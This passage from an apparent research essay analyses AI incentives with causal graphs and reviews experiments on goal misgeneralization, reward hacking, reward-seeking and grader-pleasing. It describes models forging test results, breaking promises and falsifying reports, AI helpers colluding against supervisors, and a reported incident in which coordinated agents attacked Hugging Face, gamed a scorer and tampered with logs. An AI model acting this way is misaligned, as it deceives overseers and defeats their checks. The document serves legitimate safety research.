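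This reply is convincing when the candidate goals predict different behavior. An observer who chooses to test for reward-seeking by varying the survival rate can't make the policy that always tampers look like one that uses the notes, because the policy's behavior determines the result. The reply is weaker when two candidates have always coincided, as with the reward and a score file that reads "pass". Behavior then gives the observer no basis for preferring one description until someone separates the two, as the note about a separate copy does, or finds the objective inside the network. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that looking inside the network could identify goals more robustly than behavior does, but in 2024 it described research on reverse-engineering networks as still in its infancy.

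## The view that the answer depends on how the system is divided into variables

The choice of variables also affects which part of a system appears to make the decisions. Kenton and colleagues point out that a variable is a decision, a utility or a chance node only relative to the other variables in the model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* and argue that we can determine whether a system has agency only relative to a frame of reference. A frame specifies the boundary between the system and its surroundings, which causal variables to use in tracing its actions to their source, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. Without some rule about goals, for example, we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

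If this view is right, the question of whether an incentive to tamper belongs to the training process or the trained policy is incomplete until someone specifies the variables.

### One thermometer, three models

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the point with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a workshop builds a thermometer from it (T), and the thermometer's reading is correct or incorrect (C). Three modelers describe this process with different sets of variables and apply the discovery algorithms.

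| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| B → T → C | the blueprint | the correct reading |
| T → C | the thermometer | the correct reading |
| B → T | the blueprint | the thermometer |

The first modeler finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop interpreted blueprints differently or if people measured temperature on another scale. The second modeler leaves out the blueprint and finds that a new scale would still lead to a different thermometer, so the thermometer looks like what someone chose. The third modeler leaves out the reading and finds that the designer adapts the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer.

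Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable. The first two don't contradict each other, because T̃ has a different meaning in each. In the first model, T̃ is the way the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer, which doesn't depend on the temperature scale. In the second, it is the overall distribution of thermometers, which does depend on the scale. In general, if a model leaves out a utility, the algorithm labels the utility's parents as utilities, and if it leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels the decision's children as decisions.

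The same thing can happen with the coding agent that either works on its task or edits its score file. When the model includes the reward, the reward is the utility, and the policy responds to the survival rate of forgeries only because they bring reward. If an analyst leaves the reward out, the policy still responds to the survival rate, but the model contains no downstream variable that could explain why. The algorithm therefore labels a surviving forgery a utility, along with code that passes the tests. The analyst would conclude that the agent values a forged "pass" for its own sake, although the agent has not changed.

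### The actor and the critic

Leaving out a variable can also reveal an incentive. In Christiano's graph of the actor-critic system, where only the critic is an agent, the graphical criterion indicates no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although the system as a whole tries to influence both.

Besides the two-agent graph, Kenton and colleagues give a coarser one, A → S → R, which omits the critic and the two agents' separate utilities. In this graph, both incentives are present under the criterion.

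An example with invented numbers shows why the graphs differ. Going left leads to a state with reward 0.8, and going right leads to one with reward 0.3. The critic learns these values and the actor goes left. Then the experimenter swaps the two states. The actor keeps going left if the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, but if the critic can learn again, its predictions swap and the actor goes right.

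The detailed and coarser graphs are both correct, but they describe different experiments. The detailed model includes the critic's rule, so the experimenter has to hold it fixed when testing for edges, and there is no edge S̃ → Ã. The coarser model leaves out the critic's rule, so the critic can adapt during the test, and the edge appears.

Christiano's critic-only graph, by contrast, keeps the critic's predictions and the actor's choice in the model but treats the actor's rule as fixed. If an experimenter changed the critic's predictions and let the actor learn again, the actor's rule would change.

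### Inside a network

In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward and colleagues ask whether a network's decision is its outward behavior or its internal activity. In their example, people train a network on their own feedback and use an interpretability tool to translate its internal activity into something a person can understand. The internal activity affects the network's behavior and the tool's interpretation, and people base their feedback on both.

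To find which variable is the decision, Ward and colleagues imagine retraining the network with people who reward different things. Training would then change the network's internal activity, but not how that activity determines the behavior. For example, a fixed rule might always output the word with the highest internal score. Only the mechanism of the internal activity has an incoming edge, so only the internal activity can be a decision. Ward and colleagues add that this holds when we view the world "through this set of variables".

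If a causal graph leaves out the network's internal activity, the behavior counts as the decision, because its mechanism is the whole network. Adding the activity of one middle layer as a variable splits the network into two mechanisms, and both respond to feedback because training adjusts the layers after that one as well as those before it. Abel and colleagues cite a related result by Jiang (2019), who showed that even an agent's optimal policy can depend on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. For example, the boundary could enclose all of a network's layers and its random number generator, or only the last few layers.

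Which variable is labeled as the decision affects what an analyst concludes about safety. If it is the internal activity, the tool's interpretation lies on a path from the decision to the feedback, so there may be an incentive to make the activity misleading. If the analyst keeps the internal activity in the graph but labels the behavior as the decision, the interpretation is not downstream of a decision, and the criterion indicates no such incentive. The second labeling is wrong for these variables, because retraining would not change how internal activity determines behavior. The analyst can choose which variables to include, but experiments then determine how they should be labeled.

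### Adaptation at different speeds

The line between a policy and the process that produces it also depends on how long a change lasts. MacDermott and colleagues propose intervening at different timescales, which for AI systems could include training, fine-tuning (further training of a network that has already learned general skills) and a single conversation.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a coding agent with fixed weights works through many tasks in one conversation. It can forge its score by editing the score file, and it sees whether each forgery survives. During training, it learned to forge scores until two forgeries in a row fail, and then to do the tasks properly for the rest of the conversation. Forgeries normally survive 90% of the time, and the experimenter lowers this to 10%.

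If the change lasts only the first task, the agent edits the file as usual on that task. If it lasts the whole conversation, the agent will have switched to working by the third task with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At the normal survival rate, that probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. On average, the agent switches after about 2.3 tasks at the low survival rate and after 110 tasks at the normal one.

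We can draw this as a change of plan or as one unchanging policy, as with a note in the fixed-weights test. If we treat each task as a separate round and average over the earlier results, as in the bandit construction, the graph has a mechanism edge from the survival rate to the plan. If we treat the whole conversation as one round, the policy is the unchanging rule of giving up after two failures, and there is no mechanism edge from the survival rate to the policy unless the developers retrain the agent.

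Abel and colleagues make the same point about policies in general. A policy is adaptive if we count any change in its output as adaptation, and fixed if we focus on how it always responds to the same input in the same way. They quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that what matters is what a system is adaptive to, rather than whether it is adaptive.

| The change lasts for | What can adapt | What stays fixed |
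|---|---|---|
| one task | the action, if the agent observes the change first | the plan and the weights |
| one conversation | the plan | the weights |
| a fine-tuning run | the weights, starting from their earlier values | the earlier training |
| all of training | the weights, starting from scratch | the learning algorithm |

Within a conversation, the frozen network turns experience into a plan, much as the training process does over a longer period. Training also shaped how the network does this, since it determined that the agent would give up after two failures and not after ten. MacDermott and colleagues suggest representing people's preferences about their own preferences by adding mechanism nodes for the mechanism nodes. Such nodes could also show how training shapes the way a network adapts during a conversation.

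The retraining test and the fixed-weights test therefore measure adaptation at different speeds. The difference still matters to developers. The agent in the example stops forging in a conversation where forgeries fail, but its weights haven't changed, so it starts again in the next one.

### Agents that choose their own decision rule

So far, each agent has taken the other mechanisms as given when choosing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how to represent agents that don't. It classifies decision theories, which are rules for calculating how good an option is, by the node the agent chooses, the operation it uses to calculate the results, and whether it takes its observations into account.

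The main example is Newcomb's problem. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

The choice (D) and the prediction (P) both have arrows to the payoff (U). There is also a mechanism edge D̃ → P̃, because the predictor responds to the person's decision rule. The rule therefore affects the payoff along two paths, D̃ → D → U and D̃ → P̃ → P → U. The three main theories treat these paths differently:

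- Evidential decision theory conditions on the choice, which means treating it as evidence about the rule and hence about the prediction. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. It recommends taking one box.
- Causal decision theory intervenes on the choice. This cuts the arrow D̃ → D, so the choice carries no information about the prediction. If the million is there with probability p, one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. It recommends taking both.
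- Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule, which changes the prediction too. The values are again $990,000 and $11,000, and it recommends taking one box.

In a second version, both boxes are transparent, so it matters whether an agent takes its observations into account. The predictor now fills the second box if it predicts that the person would take only that box on seeing it full. Someone who sees the million can gain $1,000 more by taking both boxes, as evidential and causal decision theory both recommend. But people who would do so rarely see the million, and their expected payoff before the boxes appear is only $11,000. Functional decision theory evaluates the whole rule without assuming that the box is full. The rule "leave the $1,000 if the second box is full" has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues call theories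 that choose a rule in this way "updateless".

The remaining difference is about what it means to intervene on a rule. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. An intervention on D̃ could change what the code does only in this agent, or wherever the code runs, including in the twin. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causality physical and the second logical. Each notion gives a different graph for the same two agents.

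Combining these distinctions gives six theories.

| Theory | Chooses | Operation | Uses observations | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | action | conditioning | yes | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | action | physical intervention | yes | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | action | logical intervention | yes | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
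| Updateless evidential | rule | conditioning | no | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | rule | physical intervention | no | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | rule | logical intervention | no | one box | one box | cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that functional decision theory has a practical weakness, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of a logical intervention from observation and experiment. They think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute, including for analyzing the incentives of machine learning systems, because it requires only information about which things occur together.

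### Tampering through a decision rule

An agent that chooses its policy can have an incentive to tamper that doesn't appear when each action is considered separately. As an example with invented numbers, suppose developers regularly retrain a reward model on people's ratings of a language model's answers. Praising the rater takes up space and lowers an answer's score by 0.1. But if the language model praises raters consistently, they become more generous, and the next reward model scores every answer 0.3 higher.

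| | Reward model learned from raters used to praise | Reward model learned from other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with praise | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Answer without praise | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An agent that treats the reward model as fixed leaves out the praise, because leaving it out earns 0.1 more in either column. After retraining, it earns 0.6 per answer. An agent that counts the effect of its policy on the reward model compares 0.8 for always praising with 0.6 for never praising, so it praises. Its policy affects the reward through the reward model, along the path D̃ → R̃ → R. An influence diagram of a single answer doesn't contain this path.

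The correctness theorem for the discovery algorithms excludes such agents through its assumptions about best responses and ties. The experiments also couldn't distinguish the two agents. When testing what affects the policy, the experimenter holds the reward model fixed, so praise carries a penalty of 0.1 and brings no benefit. Both agents will leave it out if they know that the reward model won't change. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to let the reward model respond to the policy.

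This can happen even if the agent doesn't reason about its own rule. An outer loop that compared language models after retraining their reward models could favor models that praise people, much as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma favored cooperation. Selection would then depend on the rule's effects, though the policy itself might praise people without taking those effects into account.

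The same reasoning applies when the other mechanism is an agent. Some proposals for supervising AI systems use a helper model to advise people on how to rate another model's output, and rely on the two models working against each other. Ward and colleagues point out that a helper that chooses its decision rule may recognize that the rule can influence the other model's policy. The two models could then cooperate against their human supervisors, and making both care only about the current step would not be enough to rule this out.

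Jørgensen and colleagues define a similar kind of reasoning called first mover rationality. A first mover picks its rule assuming that the other agents will then respond as well as they can, so it needs beliefs about which parts of the system are agents and what those agents want. Jørgensen and colleagues also show that a group may count as a single collective agent under some assumptions about rationality, but not when its members play best responses.

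Earlier analyses of incentives in machine learning assumed causal decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues point out that agents following other theories will face different incentives, and they suggest analyzing those incentives with mechanized graphs.

### Labels and experimental results

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes basing agency on how a system processes information, and reserves genuine agency for the highest of three classes of processing. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they have no formal proof. They also suggest that people could choose frames by how well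 the frames predict or explain behavior.

The objection is strong against anyone who wants a single answer to what counts as an agent, but weaker when the question is what happens in a particular experiment. Once someone specifies which mechanism to change, for how long, what to hold fixed and what to measure, the three thermometer modelers should all agree that announcing a new temperature scale in advance would lead to a different thermometer. Likewise, calling a coding agent with fixed weights "the policy" or "part of the training process" doesn't change whether it stops editing the score file after reading that forgeries now fail.

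This applies to measured edges. Mishra and colleagues note that edges a modeler derives from a game instead reflect assumptions about how the agents choose. Two modelers can therefore predict different results, and an experiment could show which of them is wrong.

Not every way of grouping variables is acceptable. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of replacing three variables with their sum, which is a mistake if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. In the coding task, we could combine real and forged passes into one variable for whether the score file reads "pass". This works when any "pass" earns the reward. If the developers then decide to reward only real passes, two files that both read "pass" can earn different rewards, and a model with the combined variable can't describe the repair.

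Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that treating a group of mechanisms as one variable can't turn it into an agent if none of the mechanisms respond to changes elsewhere. The result requires that the coarser model keep different inputs to the group distinct, and that each of its interventions correspond to one in the detailed model. It covers only agents whose behavior changes in at least some circumstances. Without this restriction, anything would count as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, since whatever it does is optimal.

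Researchers can also measure whether a coarser description works. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the results by treating each country as a single agent. The prediction error was 95% lower than when assuming that pollution would stay the same under a voting system that charges people for their influence on others, and 89% lower when the median vote decided. It was 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The countries therefore behaved much like agents under the first two voting rules but not under the third.

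The choice of variables can still mislead people by affecting which experiments they think to run. Someone who has drawn only the critic as an agent has no reason to check whether the system influences the state. A claim about the effect of changing "the policy" also has no definite meaning until someone says exactly what they are changing. If several copies of a network are running, for example, they may behave differently depending on whether an experimenter edits the weights of one copy or all of them.

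## What training experiments show

Several research groups have changed part of a training process, or part of what a trained network observes, and recorded how the network's behavior changed. None designed the experiments to find mechanism edges. To sort the results by test, we have to determine what each group changed and whether the network's weights could change in response. We also have to determine whether the network learned a habit, imitates text about AI, or acts for a purpose such as reward.

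### A coin that moves

Ward and colleagues illustrated intention with a CoinRun network that ran past its coin. The network comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it on 100,000 levels full of obstacles, with the coin always at the right-hand end, then fixed its weights and put the coin in random places.

This was a fixed-weights test. The rule for placing the coin changed after training, and the network could get information about the change only from the screen, much as the coding agent gets information about backups from a note.

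Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* training and tested the network on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that always moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, since a player running right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference could come entirely from the network's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the network kept jumping against the right wall with the coin behind it. However, Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own proprietary algorithm, and they scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, whose network missed the coin somewhat less often than a player who couldn't see it would have. A network trained this way may therefore respond to the coin, though weakly.

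Langosco and colleagues also trained new networks with the coin placed at random in a share of the training levels, which amounts to a retraining test. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the networks much better at going to the coin, and larger shares helped more. The learned policy therefore depends on the rule for placing the coin, so the graph has a mechanism edge from that rule to the policy.

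This result depends on a small difference in reward. If a network that ignores the coin still gets it in about 55% of the random levels, it loses 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009, or about 1% of the available reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that networks trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

Other games were less sensitive. Langosco and colleagues trained networks in a maze with the goal always in the top right corner, then trained again with the goal moved around within a region near that corner. The networks continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. An experimenter who tried only a small region could have underestimated how much the policy depends on the rule for placing the goal.

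The original CoinRun network fits the case where only the training process has the incentive. It learned from the game alone, so it can't be imitating text about AI, but it could have either a habit of moving right or a goal of getting to the right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the network passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. It therefore wasn't aiming for the wall, but it could still have had either the habit or the goal, since either would make it keep going right. Langosco and colleagues describe the behavior as goal-directed, but say they have not shown that the network contains an optimizer.

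Another of their games illustrates the difference between instrumental and terminal edges. The player uses keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the fixed network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Training had reinforced collecting keys only as a means to open chests, but the policy kept collecting them when extra keys no longer helped. A habit of editing score files could persist in the same way.

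### Closing a loophole and describing it differently

A language model has already read about cheating, and about AI systems that cheat, before reinforcement learning begins. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) suggests that this reading affects the results of training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in that study learned to cheat in coding environments with loopholes and then misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. The cheating did not lead to other misbehavior when the training instructions described it as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

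Jose and Stastny built an open version of the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any tests ran. For comparison, they also trained models on a version of the environment with every loophole closed.

The misalignment measure combined ten scores. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor. The ninth came from a test in which the model is a trading assistant. Its program will expand if one more human colleague breaks the rules, and the model has the opportunity to invent a violation. The tenth came from a test that gives the model information it could use for blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system.

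Models trained with the loopholes learned to cheat in nearly every attempt, and their misalignment scores rose. Models trained without the loopholes had lower scores. This is a retraining test because changing the rule that turns a program into reward changed the resulting policy.

Inoculation prompting keeps the loopholes and the reward the same but changes the training prompt to state that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained this way still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never did. The policy therefore depends on the wording of the training prompts as well as on the reward rule, and a mechanized graph of this system needs a node for each. The result may not hold for every model, since Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from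 inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model's responses then supported this view, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning with the loopholes, the model was more misaligned than models trained with neither the documents nor the special prompt. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without them. If the documents made no difference, the chance of those four runs having the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

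They suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and misalignment. They also trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and it adopted those views after it learned to cheat. This supports the explanation that the models imitate what they have read about systems that cheat. Habit is a less likely explanation for inventing a colleague's violation, because the coding tasks never rewarded anything like it. The misbehavior could also serve a purpose, but the experiments don't show that the purpose is reward. Showing that would require changing what earns reward after training and checking whether the behavior changes to match.

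### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Developers often train models to follow written rules before further reinforcement learning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether such rules protect a model when a later reward favors breaking them. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on rules that included never gaming an evaluation and never helping anyone cause serious harm.

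In one experiment, researchers then trained models in coding environments with loopholes. The original model's rate of cheating on separate coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the rules also learned to cheat, although on short tasks without coding they still cheated only about half as often as the original model. Using about a quarter of the training to reward them for following the rules did not reduce cheating on the coding tasks.

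This is a less clean retraining test than closing the loopholes, because it mostly compares models before and after training. Some of the increase could come from the extra training itself rather than the loopholes. The added reward failed, but the policy may still be able to respond to it. That reward applied to single questions, and Khursheed and colleagues think it might work better in environments that resemble the coding tasks.

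The other experiment rewarded models for answering a harmful request only if it was rewritten as a math problem, and penalized harmful answers to the plain version of the same request. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to the rewritten requests.

| Model and reward | After 60 training steps | After 120 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | about the same as the next row |
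| Trained on the rules | 60% | about the same as the original model |
| Trained on the rules, with some reward for following them | below 60% | 65% |

The original model started at 8%. Changing part of the reward slowed the change in the policy, which is evidence of a mechanism edge from the reward rule to the policy. Harmful answers to plain requests barely increased, so the trained models were responding to the wording of a request while their weights were fixed. But training had rewarded exactly that distinction, so the models could be following two habits, like a coding agent that has seen accurate notes throughout training.

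The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. After this training, 92% of the harmful answers from the models that had learned the rules came after an argument that the rules did not apply. One such argument was that an improvised blade was only a small weapon. For the original model, which often treated the request as an ordinary math problem, the figure was 34%. The two kinds of model had learned much the same behavior from the same reward but explained it differently. The reasoning may show how the models got past their rules, or it may be a habit from the earlier training, which included examples of reasoning that consulted the rules before answering.

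### What a model believes about its grader

A more direct test for reward-seeking is to change what a model believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* did this in two ways, using checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

The simpler method put the information in the prompt. The model received a short programming task and was told that the grader preferred one coding style while users preferred another. A second version swapped the preferences. Neither style affected whether the program worked. The difference between the two versions in how often the model used a given style measures how far it follows the grader's preference over the users'. Swapping the preferences also controls for the effects of mentioning the grader and raising suspicion of a test, since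 both versions do so equally.

This test keeps the weights fixed, and the o3 checkpoints did adapt. When the statement was in the user's message, they used a style more often if the grader preferred it than if users did, by 56 points at an early checkpoint and 69 points at a late one. When the comparison was with OpenAI's leadership instead of users, the differences were 50 points at the early checkpoint and 48 at the late one.

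However, the models often ignored the statement unless the prompt also told them to reason about everyone's preferences. For gpt-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had received safety training, adding a one-line label that encourages thoughts of being tested changed the differences in favor of the grader from 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5. In some of its reasoning, the model treated the stated conflict as a trap and chose the answer a tester would want. Following the stated grader could also be a learned habit if similar statements appeared in training.

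The study's main method fine-tunes two copies of a model on invented documents that give opposite accounts of what the grader and another authority want, rather than stating the conflict in the prompt. Strictly, this is neither a fixed-weights test, because the weights change, nor a repeat of the original training under a new reward rule, because the fine-tuning involves no reward.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

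| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers' leadership would have moved the opposite way. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

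Across four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferred style when it conflicted with another authority's. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Further training to cheat had a similar effect on two other models. Reversing the grader's preference in the documents changed gpt-oss-120b's use of the matching style by 33 points before this training and by 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the change grew from 2 to 15 points.

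Of the experiments, these provide the best evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen an incentive in the policy itself. The training process produced models that responded more strongly to beliefs about the grader, which came from text rather than from new rewards. Imitation is a weaker explanation for the coding styles, because the documents described the grader's preferences rather than the behavior of AI models. It is harder to rule out for the broken promises, because those documents described agents that earned reward by secretly violating constraints.

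The method has other weaknesses. As a check, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On three of four evaluations, the model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader over users. An increase over training is therefore stronger evidence than one model's tendency to side with the grader, because the earlier and later measurements use the same documents. But the increase comes from a single run of o3, and the prompt method did not show it consistently. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to models reasoning about the test and responding less to instructions later in training. However, they argue against the prompt method partly because it didn't produce the increase they expected.

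The study's definition of reward-seeking covers both models that want reward for its own sake and models that want it as a means to another goal, so the results could fit either a fitness-seeker or a schemer. Choosing a coding style to please a grader is not tampering, because it leaves the grader unchanged. *Measuring Reward-Seeking* warns that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process. It cites MacDiarmid and colleagues and an earlier study of reward tampering in language models, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues.

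### An incident without an intervention

In July 2026, agents running at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

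In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the activity on the board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, the evaluation they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Much of this conduct seemed aimed at what the scorer would accept, which suggests that the policy may have had an incentive of its own.

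But nobody changed the scorer while keeping everything else the same. The agents might have acted this way because they had learned a habit of probing scorers, because they were imitating accounts of hackers or rogue AI systems, or because they wanted a high score. Having many agents doesn't help much to distinguish these explanations, because the agents influenced one another through the board. Their written reasoning has the same limits as in the experiment with harmful requests. Khursheed and colleagues note that the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, so they apparently understood the restriction, but this doesn't show why they ignored it.

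The Decoder reports that METR has called for fuller investigations of such incidents. One of METR's questions is whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehavior, and a retraining test could help answer it. Another is whether an agent would have gone further under different circumstances. A fixed-weights test could address that by running the same agents with a scorer they knew they couldn't deceive.

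### The studies by test

CoinRun is the only case here in which researchers changed the same mechanism both during and after training. For language models, the evidence from during training and the evidence from after it come from different systems and different changes. None of these experiments varied how often tampering succeeds, trained a language model under each setting, and then, without further training, told each model that the rate had changed.

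| Study | What changed | Test | Result | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Position of the coin after training | Fixed-weights | The network still ran right | A habit of moving right, or a goal of getting there |
| Langosco and colleagues | Position of the coin in 2% of training levels | Retraining | The network became much better at going to the coin | A learned reaction to coins, or a goal of getting them |
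| Jose and Stastny | Loopholes in the training tasks | Retraining | Closing them led to less misalignment | Imitation of text about cheating, or a purpose |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues; Jose and Stastny | Description of cheating in the training prompts | Retraining | Models cheated without becoming broadly misaligned | Imitation of a different kind of character, or a different purpose |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Reward for breaking learned rules | Retraining, with limited controls | Models learned to break the rules | Mainly habit, though a purpose is possible |
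| *Measuring Reward-Seeking* | Grader's preference as stated in the prompt | Fixed-weights | The o3 checkpoints shifted toward the grader | Reward-seeking, a habit of following such statements, or a guess about the test |
| *Measuring Reward-Seeking* | Beliefs about the grader, through fine-tuning | Neither | The late o3 checkpoint responded more than the early one | Reward-seeking for its own sake or as a means, or imitation of the documents |
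| Wijk and colleagues | Nothing | Neither | Agents tried to make a scorer accept cheats | Habit, imitation or a purpose |
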